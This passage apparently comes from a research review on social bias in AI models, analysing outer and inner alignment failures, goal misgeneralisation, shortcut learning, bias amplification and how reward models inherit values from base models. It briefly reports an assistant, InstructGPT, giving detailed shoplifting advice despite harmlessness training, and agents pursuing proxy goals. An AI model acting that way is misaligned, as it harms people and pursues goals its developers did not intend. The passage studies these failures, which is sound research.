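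The test also applies to stereotypes, but the engineer example shows that bias can rise or fall as a model's predictions improve. Suppose a small model predicts "he" 60% of the time. As its loss on the corpus falls from 0.551 towards the minimum of 0.325, its probability of "he" rises towards 90%, so it becomes more biased. But a small model may instead have learned a crude rule and predict "he" 97% of the time, in which case it becomes less biased as it improves. Both models are learning the same target accurately. The level at which the bias settles is therefore better evidence of accurate learning than the direction in which it moves, and researchers can judge that level only if they have measured the corpus.

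Context makes the trend even harder to interpret. Take the question "A man and a woman applied for the job. Who was hired?", with "not enough information" among the possible answers. A weak predictor may respond mainly to the words "man" and "job". A stronger one may detect the format of a reading test, where the expected answer is usually "not enough information". Its bias score then falls because it predicts reading tests better, but the fiction it writes may be as stereotyped as before.

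McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, give a further reason not to attribute a failure to the training target just because it worsens with model size. They ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and gave prizes to 11 of 99 submissions. None of the 11 concerned social groups. The organisers attributed only one, a test of logical inference, to the imitation of undesirable patterns in the training data, and the others to causes such as an easy task that distracts the model from the real one. Some trends also reversed when researchers tested still larger models.

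Overt gender bias has decreased in more recent models, according to Thaler and colleagues, who cite work by Iso and colleagues on matching résumés to jobs. Bias therefore does not simply rise with ability in newer assistants. This does not refute the accurate-learning account, because developers have also changed the post-training, which can suppress a stereotype that the base model learned. A fair test of whether bias rises with ability would compare base models of different sizes trained on the same text.

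### Two assumptions about data and merit

We can say that a model learned accurately from an unjust society only if we know what its data accurately describe. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish three spaces. The construct space contains the qualities on which a decision-maker would like to base a decision, such as an applicant's perseverance, which cannot be observed directly. The observed space contains the measurements that stand in for those qualities, such as a questionnaire score. The decision space contains the outcomes, such as admission to a college. They define a process as fair if people who are close together in the construct space receive similar decisions.

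Because the construct space is hidden, a designer has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues formalise two assumptions:

- "What you see is what you get": distances between people in the observed space match their distances in the construct space to within a small error.
- "We're all equal": in the construct space, the groups have nearly identical distributions, so any large gap between their measurements comes from the measuring.

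Suppose that two groups of 100 applicants each take a test for 100 college places, and that one group's scores are ten points higher throughout. If the scores are accurate, the college should apply a single pass mark, which admits more people from the higher-scoring group. If the ten-point gap is an artefact, the college should take 50 from each group. Friedler and colleagues prove that treating people with similar measurements alike guarantees fairness if the measurements are sound and decisions can vary by degree. A yes-or-no decision can always separate two almost identical applicants. They also prove that treating the groups alike guarantees non-discrimination if the groups are equal. These guarantees fail when the assumptions are swapped. For instance, treating groups alike when they really do differ discriminates against members of the better-qualified group.

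"We're all equal" can also be read as a moral claim. On this reading, the groups may differ today, but only because of circumstances such as the quality of local schools, and the decision-maker chooses not to hold that against anyone. Both readings lead to the same mathematics but to different diagnoses of the model. If the claim is factual, the data are wrong about people, so a model that fits them has learned something false about merit. If the claim is moral, the model has learned accurately from accurate data, and the objection is to acting on what it learned. We cannot tell from the scores alone which reading is correct. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that medical cost misrepresented need because they also had records of patients' illnesses, but a college has no such second source for perseverance.

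### When a fairness constraint improves accuracy

If the data misdescribe people, making a model fairer can also make it more accurate. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove this for some simple kinds of bias in *Recovering from Biased Data*. They consider a population with an advantaged Group A and a disadvantaged Group B, which makes up a fraction r of the total. The best possible rule accepts the same share of each group and errs at random on a fraction η of the people in each. The records for Group A are sound, but each qualified person in Group B stays in the records only with probability β. The learner has unlimited data and looks for the rule with the fewest errors on those records.

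In an example with 360 people in Group A, 180 in Group B, and η and β both equal to one third, the best rule accepts half of each group. In Group B, it accepts 90 people, 60 of them qualified, and rejects 90, 30 of them qualified. Suppose two thirds of Group B's qualified members are missing from the records. Then 20 qualified and 30 unqualified people remain among those the best rule would accept, and 10 qualified and 60 unqualified people remain among those it would reject. A learner now makes fewer errors on these records by rejecting everyone in Group B than by following the best rule.

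| Rule | Errors on the biased records | Errors on the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for both groups | 160 | 180 |
| Best rule for A, reject all of B | 150 | 210 |
| Reject everyone | 210 | 270 |

Blum and Stangl add a constraint called equal opportunity, which requires the rule to accept the same share of qualified people in each group, as counted in the biased records. The best rule satisfies the constraint because it accepts two thirds of each group's qualified people, 120 of 180 in Group A and 20 of 30 in Group B. Rejecting only Group B violates it, so a learner that rejected all of Group B would also have to reject all of Group A, which would add too many errors. The constrained learner therefore finds the best rule without data on the missing people.

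In general, the constraint recovers the best rule from this kind of bias if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0.

With the numbers above, this holds as long as Group B makes up less than three quarters of the population. Otherwise, even the constrained learner rejects everyone. A similar condition applies when biased labellers mark some qualified members of Group B as unqualified. A constraint requiring equal acceptance rates fails even when the best rule makes no errors. For example, if half of each group is qualified but half of Group B's qualified members are missing from the data, the best rule accepts a third of the recorded members of Group B and half of Group A, which violates the constraint.

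These results depend on the two groups being equally qualified in reality, which is close to the factual reading of "we're all equal". They also require that qualified members of Group B go missing from the records or get mislabeled at random. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the proof to arbitrary data distributions and families of classifiers, but still assumes that the most accurate classifier is fair to begin with.

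Blum and Stangl think it is realistic to assume equal groups for some alleged crimes, where arrest rates differ far more than offending does. But if unequal schooling has left fewer members of Group B able to do a job, and the records correctly show this, the most accurate rule may violate equal opportunity. Requiring equal opportunity would then reduce accuracy, and an employer who wanted to require it would have to defend it on grounds of justice.

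## Bias as goal misgeneralisation

Sometimes a model treats groups unequally even though its training labels were right, because it relies on a pattern that happened to match those labels in training. Alignment researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and count it as an inner failure. The two accounts considered so far don't cover this case, since both trace the bias to what developers trained the model to match.

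### What counts as goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that training searches for settings of a model that score well on some function s, computed on the training data. Two settings may score equally well there and still behave differently on new data. Which one training produces depends on the inductive biases of the learning method and on chance, such as the random numbers that training starts from.

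That describes any failure to generalise. Goal misgeneralisation is narrower and has three conditions:

- Correct feedback: s rewards the right behaviour in training, and the model does well there, but it behaves badly in a new setting.
- Surviving capabilities: the model could still do the intended task in the new setting. Shah and colleagues provisionally call a model capable of a task if developers can quickly tune it to do the task well, for instance by rewording the prompt or training it on a few examples.
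- Another goal: the model's behaviour in the new setting does not fit the intended goal but does fit a different one. There must be some non-trivial task on which the model, without further tuning, scores close to the best possible.

In their main example, an agent earns rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, a partner bot visited the spheres in that order, so following the bot worked well. The researchers then replaced it with a bot that visited them in a wrong order. The agent followed the new bot skilfully past every obstacle and kept incurring penalties, although it could observe its own rewards. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. Only the first failure is goal misgeneralisation, because in the second the agent no longer did anything competently.

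Shah and colleagues count goal misgeneralisation as an inner alignment failure because the feedback is correct but compatible with several goals. In an appendix, they apply the idea to image classifiers. One classifier was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Another predicted pneumonia partly from which hospital had taken the X-ray. A third learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow, because its makers had deliberately shown it wolves only in snow. Two researchers trained a fourth to predict "criminality" from photographs of faces, and critics suggested that the non-criminals in the data were smiling while the criminals were frowning. Shah and colleagues stress that they do not endorse such research, but say that one can read the classifier's goal as detecting smiles.

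This last example fits their own definition poorly. Goal misgeneralisation requires that the model could do the intended task with a little tuning. A network may well be able to find a tumour in a photograph that also shows a ruler. But if faces contain no information about who is a criminal, no tuning will produce a classifier that detects criminals from them, and the developers' mistake was setting the task at all.

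### Why networks take shortcuts

Relying on rulers or snow is an example of shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, so its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

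Nothing in those training pictures favoured shape over position, so the network's inductive bias determined which one it used. Geirhos and colleagues trace inductive bias to the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method. The usual loss for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual optimisation methods favour simple functions. More data rarely helps, because many shortcuts reflect real regularities, such as cows usually standing on grass.

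The standard experiments on shortcuts come from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds usually appeared over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network classified 97.3% of new images correctly, but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst.

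They also trained networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. They compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, with a method that minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. They tried each method with weak and with strong regularisation, here a penalty on large weights that makes it harder for a network to fit every example.

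| Regularisation | Loss minimised | Average accuracy, new photos | Worst group, training photos | Worst group, new photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Average | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| Weak | Worst group | 94.7% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Strong | Average | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| Strong | Worst group | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.7% |

With weak regularisation, changing the objective made no difference to the worst group. Both networks fitted almost every training photograph, including those of blond men, so both were close to the optimum of either objective. The objectives therefore cannot explain why these networks fail on new photographs of blond men, which suggests that the cause is inductive bias and the failure is an inner one.

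The photographs and labels were the same in the second version, but with strong regularisation no network could fit them all, so the choice of objective affected the results. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training photographs, so a network that misclassified all of them would lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy. Minimising the average loss gave low accuracy on blond men even in training, and changing the objective raised accuracy on new photographs of them from 37.8% to 86.7%. Ngo's test is how much the training signal would have to change to prevent a failure, and by that test this version is closer to an outer failure.

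*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning. Suppose a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner, and earns a reward between 0 and 1 in each maze. Let α be the share of training mazes in which "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" lead to different behaviour. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, it may stop at this one whenever α is no larger than ε. The theorem leaves out inductive bias, so it shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible but not that it is likely.

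To fix this, they let an adversary choose the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible reward, so that ignoring the cheese loses the mouse a lot of reward. Like Sagawa and colleagues' method, this only works if the feedback in the rare cases is correct.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) found that networks given standard training still exploit shortcuts whenever the misleading correlation is strong. The networks relied almost exclusively on simple cues, such as a watermark, but less heavily on gender when classifying hair colour. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) found shortcuts in five image datasets, including CelebA and chest X-rays, and in both older convolutional networks and newer transformers.

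General-purpose models can also rely on misleading correlations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images, using 124 kinds of misleading correlation, and the best model answered only 37.1% correctly. The researchers built the test from errors made by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the questions were harder than average, and newer models may do better. Training on examples that emphasised such correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, including on kinds of correlation the model had not seen. This suggests the models already had most of the ability they needed.

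### A hair-colour classifier and a hiring tool

The CelebA network comes close to meeting all three conditions. If the labels were accurate, the feedback was correct, because each label recorded the hair colour in the photograph rather than anyone's opinion of men. The network's average accuracy shows that it can recognise blond hair, and it could probably do so on men with little tuning. *HSFM* (2026) starts from the idea that such failures often arise in the decision rule that a network applies to its features, rather than from a lack of useful features. Retraining only a network's last layer is one way to test this.

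The remaining condition, that the behaviour fits a different goal, is harder to meet. The network classifies at least 41.1% of blond men correctly, so it isn't simply labelling women blond and men dark-haired. Its behaviour is closer to detecting blond hair with a higher threshold of evidence for men, which is a mixture of the intended rule and a shortcut. The case meets the condition if a partly followed goal is enough. Hair colour matters little in itself, but a network with a higher threshold for detecting illness in one group of patients would have the same fault.

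Geirhos and colleagues also discuss Amazon's experimental hiring tool in their account of shortcut learning. The tool learned from past human decisions to predict strong candidates, and its predictions favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college.

If the past decisions favoured men, this case fails the condition of correct feedback. Suppose recruiters had hired 30% of qualified men and 15% of equally qualified women. A model that reproduced those rates would match the labels and would also predict the same recruiters' decisions next year. Using gender is a shortcut if the goal is to judge merit, but the developers scored the model on predicting hiring decisions, and gender does help predict those. The failure is therefore outer, like that of the health-care algorithm that predicted cost.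 Only a preference for men stronger than the one in the labels could count as misgeneralisation.

The 90% model from the engineer example also fails the test. Shah and colleagues take the intended goal to be whatever s rewards, which here is predicting the pronoun the author wrote. The model does this as well as possible, both on the training corpus and on new sentences like those in it.

With assistants, researchers often don't know what the feedback was. Shah and colleagues describe how InstructGPT gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless. This could have been goal misgeneralisation, but labellers had been told to put helpfulness first and might have preferred such answers. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that different labellers had scored them differently, so how to classify the failure remained unclear. Classifying an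 assistant's stereotyped answers likewise requires knowing which answers its labellers would have preferred in similar cases.

### Evidence from bias amplification

Bias amplification, in which a model shows a larger group difference than its training data, is the key evidence for an inner failure because something other than the data must have contributed. In the engineer example, the 97% model has a higher loss than a model that matches the corpus at 90%, so the objective cannot explain the extra seven points.

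This reasoning applies to the model's probabilities, but its output also depends on the decoding rule that developers choose to turn those probabilities into words. If the rule always picks the most likely word, the 90% model always writes "he", and so would a 51% model. Many systems instead sample at a "temperature" T, after raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. At T = 0.63, odds of 9 to 1 become odds of 9^(1/0.63), or about 33 to 1, and the 90% model writes "he" 97% of the time. Someone who saw only the text could not distinguish this model from the one that had learned 97%.

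Always picking the most likely answer can also be the best policy. If writers use "he" in 90% of cases, always guessing "he" matches them 90% of the time, while guessing "he" with 90% probability matches them only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that even the best possible classifier can predict one label nearly always if the data do not separate the two classes well.

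The early evidence for amplification came from forced choices of this kind. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to identify what people in photographs were doing and who was doing it. The model output only its top prediction for each image. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, but in only 16% of the model's predictions for new images. Across 212 activities, amplification averaged 5 percentage points.

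Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, returned to the same task and found an average amplification of 9.7 points in the model's top predictions and 3.2 points in its probabilities. By this measure, about a third of the effect remained when the model did not have to choose a single answer, even though the training objective rewards matching the data. They suspected overfitting, because the probabilities became more extreme as the model overfitted, but did not establish the cause.

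Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) ran a more controlled test in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They divided images into two artificial groups by inverting some of them, and varied how strongly inversion was associated with the correct label. They measured amplification with a method from *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021). That paper showed that Zhao and colleagues' measure mixes different kinds of amplification and ignores differences in group size.

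Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. When the class was easier, networks reduced the bias early in training. Very small networks amplified bias the most, probably because they had to rely on the easiest feature available. Shortcut learning would produce this pattern. The labels were correct and only associated with inversion, so a perfect classifier would not have amplified the bias.

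Outside such controlled settings, apparent amplification may come from a poor comparison. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared the share of women in pictures of people in 62 occupations, as generated by the image generator Stable Diffusion, with the share in its training images. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images but 10% of those in the generated ones.

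However, many training captions mentioned gender, while the prompts did not. People are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated it for 68% of the images of female mechanics but only 30% of those of male mechanics. When captions for engineers did not mention gender, 10% of the images showed women, exactly the same share as in the images the model generated. Across all occupations, the average gap between training and generated images shrank as the researchers made the comparison fairer.

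| Training images used for comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions that do not state a gender | 8.66 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Captions that meet both restrictions | 4.35 points |
| Any caption, with the same captions used as prompts | 0.68 points |

Most of the apparent amplification was therefore accurate learning. The last row is a lower bound, since users seldom type a training caption word for word, and some of the 4.35 points may be real amplification. Thaler and colleagues studied a base model that mentioned women less often than its corpus did. The same mismatch may partly explain that result, because their prompts left gender open while their corpus counts came from sentences with gendered words.

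Even real amplification is not always goal misgeneralisation, which requires that the model does well in training and badly in a new setting. If a model gives "he" a probability of 97% on the training corpus, training has failed to reach the optimum. If it gives 90% on the corpus and 97% when users ask about engineers, the definition fits much better. Researchers have to measure the model's probabilities in both settings to tell these cases apart.

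Recent assistants often err in the opposite direction. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) asked ten language models to invent characters in 106 occupations. Men made up less than 20% of the characters in the median occupation, compared with 47.3% in American labour statistics. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found only 7.7% more female words than male ones in the instruction-tuning data, too small a difference to account for the shift it observed during post-training.

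Goal misgeneralisation is one possible explanation. Suppose labellers rewarded answers that did not assume an engineer was a man. A model that learned to make the character a woman would have earned the same reward as one that learned not to assume a gender, but only the first would also make the characters in every other occupation women. Neither study tests this, and preference data that favoured women would produce the same result without misgeneralisation.

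### Reward models that learned from facts

A reward model can also learn a slant from feedback that seems correct. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on base models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones. The four training datasets covered everyday facts, science, encyclopaedia entries and common misconceptions. They then had each model score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

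The models scored left-leaning statements higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the gap usually grew with model size. The researchers tested two simple explanations. The first was political content in the training data, which made up about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others. They removed what they found before training. The second was that false statements and right-leaning ones shared a style, which they checked by training a very simple model that could pick up only short sequences of words. Style may explain the result for one dataset, which other language models had written, but not for the other three.

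The feedback was correct as far as anyone can tell, so the objective was not wrongly specified in the usual sense. But the other conditions are in doubt. The reward models may not have behaved badly. Some political statements make factual claims, and a good judge of truth might score one side higher on a topic such as climate change. When the two sides differ only in values, such as on how much to tax the rich, neither position is true, and the datasets did not show how to score such statements.

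The behaviour also doesn't fit a single alternative goal such as "prefer the left", because the slant was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions and reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned about politicised topics in pretraining, and they acknowledge that using a language model to write the political statements may itself have introduced biases. Their result shows that correct feedback does not guarantee an even-handed reward model, but it does not establish goal misgeneralisation.

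### Whether a stereotype can be a goal

One objection to treating bias as goal misgeneralisation is that a stereotype is not a goal. A text predictor that writes "he" after "the engineer" is not pursuing any outcome. If this pattern counts as a goal, any consistent error would seem to count as one too.

Shah and colleagues avoid the objection by defining goals purely by behaviour. On their definition, a model has a goal in some setting if its behaviour there amounts to doing a task well, even if it has no internal representation of the goal and no desire to pursue it. This is much broader than Hubinger and colleagues' account, which covers only networks that search for ways to meet an objective. It allows "write the typical pronoun" to be a goal.

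The definition still excludes many cases of bias. A face recogniser that makes erratic mistakes about one group is biased, but it is not doing some other task well. The CelebA network is a borderline case for the same reason. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024), separates biases that arise from spurious correlations from those that arise because a group attribute is inherently related to what the model predicts. Goal misgeneralisation applies most naturally to the first kind.

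The behavioural definition leaves out the reason alignment researchers worry about goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation as similar to shortcut learning, but with the emphasis on shortcut reward functions instead of shortcut policies. A shortcut policy is a fixed habit, whereas an agent with a shortcut reward function would find new ways to reach the same end, as the mouse does when it navigates an unfamiliar maze to the usual corner.

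Amazon's hiring tool inferred gender without names. The biased labels are a simpler explanation for this than a learned goal of favouring men, since any detail that correlates with gender helps to predict decisions that favoured men. To show that a model pursues a biased outcome in the stronger sense, researchers would have to stop training it, block one route to that outcome and see whether it finds another.

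## How bias passes from pretraining into the reward model

The classifications so far compare a model with a single training objective, but an assistant is trained on several, and developers build the later ones partly from models trained in earlier stages. To make a reward model, they usually take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single score, and train it on labellers' choices. During reinforcement learning, the drift penalty also keeps the assistant close to its starting model, π₀. A stereotype from pretraining can therefore enter the assistant's objective through both the reward and the penalty.

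### Bias carried by the penalty

Korbak's formula for the best possible policy under a penalised reward, π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, has a short derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026). Training looks for the probabilities π(x) that maximise

Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π₀(x)),

subject to the probabilities summing to one. At the maximum, every answer x satisfies r(x) − β(ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) + 1) + λ = 0, where λ is a constant that enforces the sum. Solving for π(x) gives the formula above. Each of the starting model's probabilities is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

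Comparing two answers removes Z:

π*(he)/π*(she) = [π₀(he)/π₀(she)] · exp((r(he) − r(she))/β).

In the engineer example, the first factor is 9, so equal rewards leave the odds at 9 to 1, and even odds require a reward gap of about 2.2β in favour of "she". GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that weakening the penalty does not change the odds when the rewards are equal. Equal rewards are common when an automatic check supplies the score, because two correct solutions to a maths problem about an engineer earn the same reward whichever pronoun they use.

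Under the loss used to train reward models, a score gap of g means a predicted probability of σ(g) that labellers will choose the higher-scoring answer. To produce the gap of 2.2β that cancels the stereotype, labellers would have to prefer "she" 90% of the time if β = 1, and about 55% of the time if β = 0.1. But a weak penalty also magnifies a slant in the other direction. If the reward model instead favours "he" by the same small margin, the odds of "he" rise from 9:1 to 81:1, and the assistant writes "he" almost 99% of the time.

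Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the penalty for moving away from the starting model distorts the assistant's answers even when the reward model is perfect. They want an assistant to give each answer as often as people prefer it, and they call any departure from those proportions a bias, in the statistical sense. With β = 1, the assistant's preference between two answers is the starting model's preference multiplied by the reward model's, rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the starting model writes "he" 90% of the time, while 70% of labellers prefer "she" and the reward model matches them exactly. The weights are 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for "he" and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for "she", so the assistant still writes "he" 79% of the time. If the starting model gives an answer a probability of zero, no reward can raise it.

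Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for varied answers, so the optimum no longer depends on the starting model. But the starting model also keeps the text fluent. One small model trained with the bonus alone had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with 7 under the standard method (lower perplexity means more predictable text). The practical version therefore applies the bonus only to answers that are already fairly likely under the starting model. It brought two models 29% and 41% closer to their reward models' preferences. If the reward model is biased, this method reproduces that bias more closely.

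GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty but raise the reward for good answers that are unlikely under the starting model. In the engineer example, this would mean adding β ln 9 to the reward for "she". Their method made answers more diverse without lowering quality, but they did not test it on stereotypes. Someone would also have to decide that the two pronouns are equally good answers.

Real training rarely reaches the optimum that the formula describes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often give much the same result as stopping training once the model has drifted a set distance. With either method, an assistant that stays close to its starting model will probably keep much of that model's stereotype.

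### Inherited bias against transgender and nonbinary people

*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2024) examines 16 open models for this kind of inheritance, covering two sizes each of Llama and Pythia at different stages of training. The training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss compares the new model's probabilities with those of a frozen reference model, so the starting model is part of the objective here too.

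The researchers gave the models openings such as "Alex is genderfluid and" and used a classifier to judge whether the continuation portrayed the person negatively. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the portrayal was negative for transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse identities than for binary ones.

| Model | Base | Instruction tuning | DPO from base | Instruction tuning, then DPO |
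|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO applied directly to the base model narrowed the gap in three of the four cases, though barely in Llama 7B. In all four, the gap was larger when DPO started from an instruction-tuned model, so much of the extra bias came from instruction tuning rather than pretraining. Ovalle and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have taught the models to repeat hostile content that the preference data included only to demonstrate refusals.

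They also checked whether a reference model's leaning towards stigmatising sentences about these groups predicted the final model's choices. It did so weakly in Llama, with correlations of 0.08 to 0.21. In Pythia the correlations were near zero or negative, so the final model does not always inherit the reference model's bias.

### Reward models and the values of their base models

The second route is through the reward itself. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models keep the values of the language models they are built from. They studied ten leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma.

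The method, exhaustive token search, comes from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The researcher asks a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and has the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. In that paper, a Gemma-based reward model scored variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

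The 2026 study measured such differences with a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals. Communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. The researchers asked 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For most of this analysis, they scored only dictionary words to save computing time.

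For the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, a difference divided by the standard deviation) were 0.40 to 0.43, conventionally a medium effect. These preferences are relative, since even Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens (3.67 versus 2.33 on average). Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

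The researchers then looked for the same difference in the language models from which the reward models were built. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 nouns from the dictionary, and found the difference in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions.

They also worked backwards from the penalised-reward formula. If one model were a fine-tuned version of another, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities would give the reward that produced the change. They weighted this quantity so that very unlikely tokens would not dominate, then calculated the reward that would turn the small Gemma model into the small Llama one. The highest-scoring token was "Freedom", and the lowest, apart from a formatting mark, was "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

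These comparisons don't show whether enough preference training would remove the difference. To find out, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the two small instruction-tuned models, with identical data and settings, and examined them every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for words such as "families". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, with a gap remaining.

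On a second dataset, the researchers varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000 and needed roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. In a further experiment, the gap between Llama and Alibaba's Qwen remained even at the largest number of pairs. It also remained in reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may have preserved its values too, so this result does not show that more data alone would fail.

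The controlled runs give good evidence that a reward model's scores depend on its starting model as well as on its preference data. The runs used models of only 2 to 3 billion parameters. They also started from instruction-tuned versions, so the link to pretraining rests on the comparison of word probabilities. The most important limitation for societal bias is that the experiments could not measure unequal treatment of groups. None of the prompts mentioned a group, and a preference for agency or communion is not a prejudice against one. Inheritance might also explain the political lean that Fulay and colleagues found in reward models trained on factual statements, but nobody has shown that it does.

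Other researchers have found group bias in reward models without tracing it to pretraining. Christian and colleagues (2025) found that reward models gave low scores to references to groups such as "Black people" and "Jews". They suspect this is a side effect of training models to be harmless, which would place the cause in the preference data. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on White Mainstream English and African American Language. On average, the models agreed with human preferences 4 percentage points less often after software translated the texts into African American Language. All 17 scored the translated answers lower than the originals. But on pairs written by people, only six favoured the mainstream version, so the translation software may explain part of the result.

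### Stereotypes in stronger reward models

If reward models learned only labellers' preferences, one might expect the models that best predict those preferences to have the least unwanted bias. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models for bias and examined five strong ones in depth. They compared the results with scores on RewardBench, a public benchmark that measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers.

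One test used 2,123 sentence pairs from StereoSet. In each pair, one sentence fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. The results for Skywork-8B, a leading Llama-based reward model, show how an overall score can mislead.

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Skywork-8B scored the anti-stereotype higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
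| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because opposite leanings cancel out. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the wider set, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and 12 preferred occupational ones. None significantly preferred the reverse in either category.

Among the 24 models with published RewardBench scores, those with higher scores tended to be more accurate on questions of safety, morality and ethics (a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also tended to be better at avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52), but not about gender (−0.37, which could be chance). When Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only within the same base-model family, the correlations for race and religion disappeared. They conclude that a model's base-model family predicts stereotype avoidance better than its benchmark score does.

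This finding fits the idea that reward models inherit bias, and unlike the findings on agency and communion, it concerns social groups. But the evidence is observational. Model families also differ in age, size and preference data, and nobody held these constant here, whereas Christian and colleagues did.

A second test counts against a simple version of the inheritance account. Ghazaryan and Dönmez presented sentences about workers that differed only in a pronoun. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher than the female one in 73% of pairs. INF-ORM-70B, which also started from Llama 3.1 and was trained on data derived from Skywork's, did so in only 53%. The researchers suggest that such preferences depend largely on the individual training run. They may also depend on the prompt, since an explicit instruction to complete the text reduced Skywork-8B's figure to 61%.

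### An inner failure at one stage and an outer failure at the next

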